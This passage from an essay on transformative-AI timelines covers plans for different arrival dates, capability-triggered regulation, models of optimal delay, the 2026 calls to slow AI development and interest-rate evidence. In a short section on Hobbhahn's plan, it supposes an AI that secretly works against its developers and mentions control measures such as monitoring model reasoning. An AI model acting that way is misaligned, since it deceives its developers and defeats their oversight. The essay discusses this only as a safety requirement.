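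In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median forecast to the end of 2029, because AI had affected the real world less than he expected. In November he returned it to around the end of 2027 in a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. A reader who had used the later date to justify starting a two-year degree in autumn 2026 would now expect to graduate about six months after Jurkovic's median date. A plan for this interval therefore needs steps that are useful on their own, in case the forecast changes again before the plan is finished.

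In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, thought it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, he asked AI companies for a plan and drafted his own. At a minimum, his draft requires that nobody be able to steal the most capable models and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research not be secretly working against its developers.

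Hobbhahn put measures that might meet these requirements in a first layer. They include monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and limiting what an untrustworthy model can do. A second layer contains work he considered important but less urgent, such as researching how models work internally and building a safety-first culture inside companies. He chose tools that people could improve within two years and left harder problems for AI to help solve.

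A commenter on *What's the short timeline plan* objected that the draft assumes governments won't get involved, and proposed a second plan in case technical tools aren't enough and governments have to improve security and oversee development. This criticism seems fair. California introduced and passed SB 53 within nine months of Hobbhahn's post, so two years was enough time for at least some government action.

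### Five to ten years

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, that sceptics have also shortened their timelines. When they say human-level AI is a long way off, they now often mean ten or twenty years, which is very little time for policy. The pace of the AI Act supports her argument. At that pace, governments would need more than ten years to propose one such law, enforce it against general-purpose models, and then do the same with a second.

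If AI arrives in eight years, slow measures have to start now. A government has time to train specialist regulators, negotiate technical standards and take part in several rounds of treaty talks, but not if it waits until the date is clearer. A company has time to build a chip factory and use it for a few years. A new nuclear plant that took as long to build as Vogtle would still come too late.

Plans that depend on today's officials and companies lose much of their value if the breakthrough is further away. A commenter replying to Elmore gave the example of someone who specialises in influencing one political party. Specialising in Republicans makes sense if AI arrives before January 2029, but Democrats have roughly even odds of holding the presidency after that.

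Someone who starts medical school in autumn 2027 will finish training between 2034 and 2038. Even if AI arrives in 2034, it has to reach hospitals before it can affect a doctor's income. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, and gives 10 years as a naive guess for AI. On that guess, the doctor would have about six to ten years of practice before AI was in common use, though AI could shorten that time by organising its own adoption. Once AI is in common use, it might help doctors instead of replacing them.

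### Several decades

The best-known plan for a long wait is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Even if AI models improve quickly, people still have to build useful products around them, and organisations have to change how they work. Their forecast is mainly about how AI will spread, so it could be right even if a laboratory builds a very capable system soon.

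Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, because they expect this to reduce competition and leave society vulnerable if one of them fails. With decades available, governments can pass a law, see how it works and correct it several times. Emergency powers have little use on that timescale, and detailed rules for today's models would be obsolete long before AI had transformative effects.

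Every project in the table can finish within this interval, and most can repay their cost. Companies can build power stations, and students can choose careers much as they would without AI. Few measures have to start this year. The exceptions are those in which later progress depends on earlier work, such as a new field of research, where each generation of researchers trains the next.

If AI spread slowly, governments would have decades to adapt their labour laws, but no extra time to respond to a model that can break into banks. The spread may not be slow. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI has so far spread faster than personal computers did in nearly every way.

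### Collingridge's dilemma

Starting early is not always better, so governments hesitate to begin every slow measure today. The sociologist David Collingridge explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time people know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

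The AI Act shows the first half of the dilemma, since its original draft missed the kind of AI that legislators soon cared about most. Leaded petrol shows the second half. American drivers began using it in 1923, and scientists warned of the danger within a few years, but by then carmakers and refiners were adapting to it. The United States didn't finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996.

A shorter wait makes the dilemma worse because governments don't speed up along with the technology. Suppose the danger becomes clear halfway through the wait. If AI is 30 years away, governments have 15 years left, enough to pass two laws that each take as long as the AI Act did. If it is eight years away, they have four years, which is too short for even one such law. If it is two years away, they have one year, about as long as SB 53 took. If it is nine months away, they have four and a half months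 and can use only emergency measures.

AI is easier to foresee when it is close, but people writing rules for 2027 have too little time to act on what they know, while those writing rules for 2050 have plenty of time but don't know what they are regulating.

Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. A legislature can do this by giving a law an expiry date, or by letting a regulator update technical details without a new law.

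### Rules that wait for a capability

Legislators can also avoid the dilemma by writing a rule early but applying it only once AI shows a specified capability. They then don't have to guess when that will happen, and companies don't pay to comply until there is evidence of danger. Several AI companies have adopted rules of this kind for themselves.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has.

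A precise threshold can still be hard to apply. METR's estimate of 1.9 for the speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark scores has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express, and the threshold of 2 is well within that range. Cotra's reading is easier to defend because the rule also counts progress that the company expects, but honest people could still disagree about the same data.

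The measurement can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. It published the review 16 weeks after that date, when Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. Nothing terrible happened in between, but the delay used up some of the time that an early warning is meant to provide.

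Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has reached its own threshold, because the company can withhold the evidence. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence. ETV Bharat reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its policy.

How early a trigger has to be depends on how long the response takes. If a capability doubles every d months and the response takes R months, the trigger has to be lower than the dangerous level by a factor of

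2^(R/d)

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 8 |
| 5¼ years, as for the AI Act | 512 | about 55,000 |

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours, and the length of the tasks it can complete doubles every four months. A government that needs a year to respond should act when models can complete 250-hour tasks. A government as slow as the EU should have acted years ago, when models could complete tasks of about two minutes. Acting that early runs into the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody knew at that stage what the danger would look like.

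The calculation assumes steady growth and a known level of danger, and neither assumption holds in practice. But it suggests that responding faster may be more useful than searching for the perfect threshold. If California gives itself the power in advance to order shutdowns, it will need days to respond instead of a year. Regular access for outside evaluators would also shorten the time measurement takes. A government that uses a capability trigger therefore does not have to predict the date, but it still has to prepare before the trigger is reached.

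### What suits every interval, and what conflicts

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it assumes that AI won't arrive in 2027, and also bad if it assumes that AI will and has no fallback. Many plans fail this test. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives some idea of what would pass. Its co-authors, drawn from both works in its title, disagree sharply about how soon AI will transform the world, but they all support more transparency from AI companies, outside audits and governments with the expertise to follow the technology.

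These measures can begin within months and stay useful for decades. The same is true of protecting whistleblowers, reporting serious incidents and preventing the theft of models. Congress could require all three quickly if it had the votes. A government would have little reason to regret them even if AI took thirty years to arrive, because they would help it write better laws in the meantime.

Whether other measures help or do harm depends on when AI arrives. In Jurkovic's plan for AI that is three years away, the government takes close control of a few companies and keeps dangerous models from the public. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for AI that is decades away needs many developers and wide access, so that society can find weaknesses and learn to cope with them. Restricting access when AI is thirty years away may protect today's leading companies from competition for a generation. But if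 a government leaves access open when AI is one year away, it may not have time to reverse that decision.

Foundations face a similar conflict over when to spend their money. One that expects AI in 2027 should spend most of its money on people who can start immediately, while one that expects AI in 2045 should save much of it for later. A foundation can split its money between the two, whereas a student has to choose between taking a job now and spending the next two years at university.

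Some conflicts between policies are easier to reduce. A legislature could limit access to the most dangerous models for three years and require a new vote to extend the limit. If AI arrives in 2028, the limit will be in force. If it doesn't, companies will have lost three years of sales and research, and legislators will have better evidence when they vote again.

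## Is it worth trying to move the date?

Governments and companies can bring a breakthrough forward by funding research, or delay it by restricting chips or suspending work. Even if nobody can prevent it permanently, a few more years of preparation might make it safer. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the risk falls and how much people lose by waiting.

### When delay pays

Suppose that a breakthrough is worth V if it succeeds today and nothing if it fails. The risk of failure, R(t), falls as people prepare. But each year of delay also costs a share δ of the breakthrough's value. Launching it after t years is then worth, on average,

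V × e^(−δt) × (1 − R(t))

Waiting a little longer raises this value as long as

(yearly fall in R) / (1 − R) > δ

If the risk is 20% and falls by 2 percentage points a year, another year of preparation raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5% (2/80). Delay is therefore worthwhile only if δ is below 2.5%, and launching at once is better if δ is higher.

The threshold drops slightly as the risk falls, because the same 2 points are a smaller share of a higher chance of success. With δ at 2.2%, the best wait is about five and a half years, but it raises the expected value only from 80% of V to 80.6%. With δ at 1%, the best wait is the full ten years until the risk is gone, which raises the expected value to 90% of V. So two people who agree about the risk can still disagree about delay because they choose different values of δ, and much of that disagreement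 is ethical.

### Counting all future lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much is lost by delaying space settlement if every future life counts. If ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling it.

Despite this seemingly overwhelming case for speed, Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a minute share of what the future could hold, whereas extinction loses all of it. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. In the model, that corresponds to a δ of about one billionth a year, and a fall in risk of 2 percentage points a year is 25 million times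 the threshold.

This makes waiting look safer than it is, because a war or an engineered disease could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against such background dangers. For someone who counts all future lives, δ is roughly the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI is 20%, delay is still worthwhile as long as the AI risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

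### Counting people alive today

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about existing lives have more reason to hurry, since they must also consider the risk that those alive now will die of old age first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how much they should hurry to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

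He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

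When people can also choose to wait, the best delay is

(1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch now. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
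|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Nobody can yet measure how fast safety work reduces the risk, but with a 50% risk today, that rate can change the best wait from zero to more than nine years.

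Bostrom then varies his assumptions. A 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, which is close to the worked case above, justifies a wait of 8.1 months. If people also care 3% less about each later year, the wait grows to 2.6 years, because the centuries they might gain count for less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch now. Adding a typical aversion to risk brings the wait back up to 1.1 years, when there would still be an 18% chance that everyone dies.

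Bostrom's annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, is more than three times the current rate, so it overstates the harm of waiting. He says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. People have an average of 40 years left, but far fewer than one in 40 die each year now because most of their deaths are decades away. With a constant death rate of 0.76%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of 8 months. The right answer is somewhat shorter than 11 years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

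The next table compares the ethical views, again assuming a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year. The first row is Bostrom's, and the others use the same method with a different loss from delay.

| Whose lives count | Best wait | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive today, at the current death rate | about 11 years | 6% |
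| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly chance of another catastrophe | 29 years | 1% |
| All future people, with no other dangers | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |

Delay also affects people alive today unequally. Someone with ten years to live loses roughly 10% of their chance of benefiting with each year of delay, while a healthy 20-year-old loses less than 0.1%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would probably also mean launching sooner.

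### Arriving early and launching late

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a more detailed model that separates the arrival of AGI from its launch. Before AGI arrives, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards they can test AGI itself, so he assumes that safety work speeds up, cutting the remaining risk at 70% a year for 0.3 years and then at 25% a year for another year, before it slows down again.

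If AGI existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause before launch would be 1.3 years. If AGI were five years away and people could bring it forward, the best plan would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The length of the pause comes almost directly from the assumptions. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because he assumes safety progress slows at those points. The plan also requires developers to stop just when they have the most to gain by launching. Bostrom thinks leaders may have more control over that pause than over the arrival date, but he also says any company's current lead is only a few months. A company that raced to arrive first might have to launch before the pause was over.

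He adds that nobody should fix the length of the pause in advance if tests can show how dangerous the system is. Developers should launch sooner if the system keeps passing the tests and later if it keeps failing. This works only if developers are willing to act on a bad result.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. Bostrom says that he is examining only one ethical view and wouldn't endorse it all things considered. But the table shows how much the choice of ethical view matters. A government that gives even modest weight to future people shouldn't adopt the 8-month answer.

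Häggström also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of dying soon in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's calculation can't resolve this objection, because it estimates what would be good for people, and people can reasonably refuse a gamble that raises their life expectancy.

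On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If failure is as bad as success is good, launching is worth V × (1 − 2R) rather than V × (1 − R). In the worked case, delay is then worthwhile at any δ below 6.7%, instead of 2.5%.

Bostrom calculates what would happen if ordinary medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence, but another reader complained that he never estimates how likely this is. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. A government that wanted to reduce the harm from delay could therefore fund research on ageing.

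### Objections to delay

A company that pauses alone may only change who launches first. Suppose its AI carries a 20% risk, which another year's work would cut to 16%, while a careless rival's AI carries a 40% risk. If the first launch settles the outcome, the pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival has less than a 1 in 6 chance of launching during that year. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if they cooperated.

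This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against a joint pause. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle, though he warns that either side could cheat. Without an agreement, a leader could still pause until its rivals catch up, but at present that pause would last only a few months.

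If researchers learn nothing during a pause, R doesn't fall and any delay is a loss. In 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training AI more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Amodei says that models at the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people in significant ways. Researchers could therefore have learnt little about those dangers from them. Pausing too early may also make people less willing to accept a later pause.

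Amodei replies that today's models do show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. Bostrom would expect it to be worth more still once AGI exists. But governments can't safely leave everything until then, because the inspections and agreements needed for a joint pause take time to set up.

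Computing power could accumulate during a pause and make later progress more abrupt. If the amount available doubles every year, developers who resume after two years will have four times as much, and could make a two-year advance in one step. Society would then have less chance to adapt to weaker systems first. A government could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well as training, or by making developers scale up gradually after the pause. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they weren't allowed to use. Better algorithms are harder to hold back, since researchers can invent some of them without large computers. Slowing development instead of stopping it would leave less to catch up on.

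A temporary pause might become permanent, which matters even to people who aren't in a hurry. Suppose a two-year delay would cut the risk from 20% to 12%, and a permanent ban would be worth nothing. With δ at 2.5%, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of it becoming permanent is below about 4%. With δ near zero, the limit is still only 9%.

The most direct objection to delay is that people will die waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for slower progress, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If superintelligence could end all deaths at once, delaying it by a year would lead to about 62 million more deaths. But in the worked case, that year also lowers the chance that everyone dies by 2 percentage points, which saves 164 million lives on average. Deaths during the wait are therefore a reason to want each year of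 delay to reduce the risk substantially, but they don't rule delay out.

The objection is also weaker if superintelligence would do less for health. If it gave people 20 extra years instead of more than 1,300, the best wait under Bostrom's formula would be almost 11 years, even with the high death rate he assumes. Doctors could also still use existing AI if progress slowed.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

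In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. People who disagree about the best date can still support it, because a government that is able to pause can decide later whether to do so.

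Amodei went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
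3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with the rest of the world, including China.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

In the model, Amodei's two-year delay benefits people alive today only if it cuts a 20% risk to below 15.9% at Bostrom's death rate, or below 18.8% at the current one. Someone who thinks the risk is only 2% should reject the delay at Bostrom's rate, because people alive today would lose more by waiting than they could gain even if the risk were removed entirely. People may therefore disagree about slowing AI down because they disagree about how dangerous it is today.

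Neither the American nor the Chinese government, the two that matter most, welcomed the proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some reason to think so, because he also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips and insists that a slowdown must not let it overtake the United States. Those restrictions would benefit American companies that are already ahead, including his own.

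By the end of November, Amodei had proposed principles for legislation and committed Anthropic to a specific waiting period. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Amodei's second essay, which promises that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a "first small step". Häggström finds it so inadequate that he is almost speechless. If dangerous AI is six generations of models away, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods add up to only 84 days.

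Even at Bostrom's death rate, an 84-day delay would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% risk by just half a percentage point. But anyone who thinks that making AI safe will take many years would expect such a short delay to help little.

One of those people, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says that Anthropic would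 stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

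## Do markets and the public act as if the date mattered?

Most people can't change when transformative AI arrives, but they can prepare for it by saving, borrowing or retraining. If many of them expect it soon, some of that preparation should be visible before it arrives. Economists have looked for signs of this preparation mainly in interest rates, because long-term lenders have to think decades ahead.

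### Why an expected breakthrough should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. If many people expect this, borrowers have to offer lenders more. The standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + γg + k − u

- ρ is time preference, the rate at which people discount later consumption merely because it is later.
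- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer.
- k is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.
- u allows for uncertainty, since people who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the last two terms are zero, the rate is 3%. If growth rose to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add 5 percentage points, because people gain nothing from savings they won't live to spend. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) conclude that the prospect of transformative AI should raise long-term real rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise companies' profits, but higher interest rates would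 make those future profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction would also lower share prices.

The arrival date determines which interest rates should rise. If AI were certain to raise growth from 2% to 30% 15 years from now, the 10-year rate would stay at 3%, because a 10-year loan ends before growth rises. The 30-year rate would be 17%, because half of the loan's term would fall in the period of fast growth.

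When the date is uncertain, the effect is much smaller. The table shows how many percentage points the expectation of AI would add to interest rates under a constant hazard, the same jump in growth and a γ of 1.

| Median arrival | 10-year rate, if AI raises growth | 30-year rate, if AI raises growth | Any rate, if AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 years | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
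| 60 years | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

However rich AI made people, the figures in the growth columns could never exceed those in the last column. At worst, a bond's payment is worthless to its owner if AI has arrived, but it keeps its full value if AI hasn't. Interest rates can therefore test confident early forecasts well, but not modest ones. If investors gave AI a 20% chance of arriving within 30 years, the 30-year rate would rise by at most 0.7 percentage points, which would be hard to tell apart from the effects of government borrowing.

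Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument as a forum post in January 2023. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting the shortest possible timelines", meaning those of up to ten years. The table supports them, since a median of ten years should have added more than 4 points to long-term rates. They accepted that markets might be wrong, but thought it reasonable to start by assuming they weren't.

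If markets are wrong, people who expect AI soon could profit by betting on higher rates. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end loses about a quarter of its price if its yield rises by one percentage point. But someone who bets against such bonds earns nothing until other investors change their minds, which may take years, and the profit is useless if AI kills everyone before it can be spent. So the incentive to correct the market is weaker than usual, especially for people who expect AI to kill everyone.

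### Whether growth raises rates in practice

The theory is of little use unless interest rates track growth. To check, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields measure the real rate directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. This is weak evidence on its own, because the oldest series, Britain's, starts in 1985, and the 20-year periods beginning in 1985 and 1986 have 19 years in common.

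Their broader test uses 30 years of professional inflation forecasts from 89 countries to estimate real rates on ordinary bonds, with similar results. Earlier research had found a weak or even negative link between growth and interest rates, but much of it used short-term rates or other measures of inflation, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025). The June 2026 version of the study still reports that medium-term real rates rise with both expected and actual growth. But ordinary differences in growth between countries are far smaller than growth of 30% a year, which no large economy has ever sustained.

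Economists have also questioned the theory itself. The blog post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth meant only more of the goods people already buy, an extra dollar would matter less in the future. But if growth brought new goods, such as a treatment that slows ageing, an extra dollar might matter more. People who expected the treatment in 2040 would then have a reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rates might not rise in models where the variety of goods keeps growing, or where consumers are short-sighted.

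People may also respond less to the risk of extinction than the formula implies. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will kill everyone before they retire still has a 70% chance of needing a pension. Under the formula, they would save somewhat less, but they may not adjust their savings at all.

The simplest explanation for low rates is that most people don't expect AI to raise growth much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run. With γ at 1, the extra half point of growth would add half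 a point to interest rates.

Investors who expect very capable AI within a few years could still lend for thirty years at low interest rates if they don't expect it to transform the economy soon. Low rates are therefore evidence against an early economic transformation, but much weaker evidence against the early arrival of very capable AI.

*The Real Rate Has Turned* (2026), published in August by the data company Haver Analytics, reports that real interest rates have risen across advanced economies and will probably stay higher. But AI can raise rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, explains that companies' heavy investment in data centres pushes rates up, although lower investment in housing offsets this for now. A central banker's speech published by the BIS, an organisation of central banks, suggests that this pressure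 could later reverse if AI increases inequality, because the rich save more. We can't tell from the level of interest rates today how much they reflect the current building boom and how much they reflect beliefs about 2040. Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates when he recorded Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) in March.

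Central bankers also have a practical reason to care whether people see a boom coming. In Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, compares 1995 and 1999, two years in the 1990s boom. In 1995 few people had noticed that productivity was rising, so output could grow without much inflation. By 1999 everyone knew, and asset prices already reflected it. He argues that the Federal Reserve should be more willing to raise rates in conditions like those of 1999. His reasoning fits the formula, because people who expect to be richer start spending before the extra goods exist.

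### Saving to own a share of AI

The basic formula assumes that everyone benefits from growth. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, asks what happens if people expect to compete for the benefits. His model has five steps:

1. Identical households work, spend and save, and all of them have the same forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.
2. When it arrives, AI replaces all human labour, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn now go to whoever controls the AI.
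3. Each household's share of this AI labour depends permanently on how much capital it owns on the arrival date. In the main version, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.
4. Households save more beforehand to get ahead of one another. Because they all do so, nobody gets ahead, and each receives the same share as if none of them had tried.
5. A household that lends money can't use it to buy capital, so lending would put it behind in the contest. It will lend only at an interest rate high enough to make up for this.

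Maresca calculates interest rates under two arrival distributions, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other on those from Metaculus:

| How AI labour is shared out | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| In proportion to wealth | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| In proportion to the fourth power of wealth | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

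The first row assumes no contest, as if the government gave every household an AI worker to replace its lost wages. In that case, expected growth raises only the long-term rate. With a contest, the one-year rate rises to between 10% and 16%, and the date has a large effect. Under the Metaculus forecast, households have to secure their share sooner because it gives more probability to the next few years than Cotra's does. The one-year rate is very high for the first five years and then falls, while under Cotra's forecast it rises more gradually.

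How strongly wealth affects the shares hardly matters, as long as it has some effect. The assumption that only capital counts in the contest matters more. A government bond is also wealth, and its owner could presumably use it to buy a stake in an AI company. If bonds counted equally, lenders wouldn't need compensation for falling behind, so the interest rate would equal the return on capital, which falls as households build up savings. The contest could then lower interest rates instead of raising them.

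The model's households also start by saving about 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. He suggests that limits on borrowing, differing beliefs and more gradual automation would make their behaviour more realistic. Real households save far less, so either they don't expect such a contest or they don't respond to it as the model assumes.

A year later, Maresca reached the opposite conclusion about interest rates in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), using a model in which households are no longer identical. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who depend on wages may expect to become poorer even as the economy booms, so they buy safe bonds, which pushes the rate down. Shares return over 20 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, compared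 with 6 before.

### Bond yields around new AI models

If theory can't settle whether news of faster progress should raise or lower interest rates, we can check how rates move when such news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi did this for 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they report that yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single final payment by about 2%, which is a large move in such a heavily traded market.

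Many other things move bond yields, so the researchers compared the results with those for randomly chosen dates in the same years. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, yields fell by more than chance would easily explain, even allowing for the number of different bonds tested. Over a window twice as long, chance would produce a result this large about 13% of the time. The evidence is therefore better for a fall around the release than for one that lasts six weeks.

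Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to test whether investors were responding to good or bad news about AI progress. The median forecast date for the first general AI system moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the date moved earlier, and only those falls were statistically significant. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the date moved earlier by a larger amount. For 20-year bonds, the rank correlation was 0.59 over that window, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only 0.17 over the longer one.

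The simple formula predicts the reverse. If investors thought a new model brought faster growth or extinction closer, yields should have risen. A 2025 blog post, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, reproduced the summary of an earlier version of the study, and the blogger answered the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise new models wouldn't move the price of assets not directly related to AI.

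#### Lower growth, or fewer extreme outcomes

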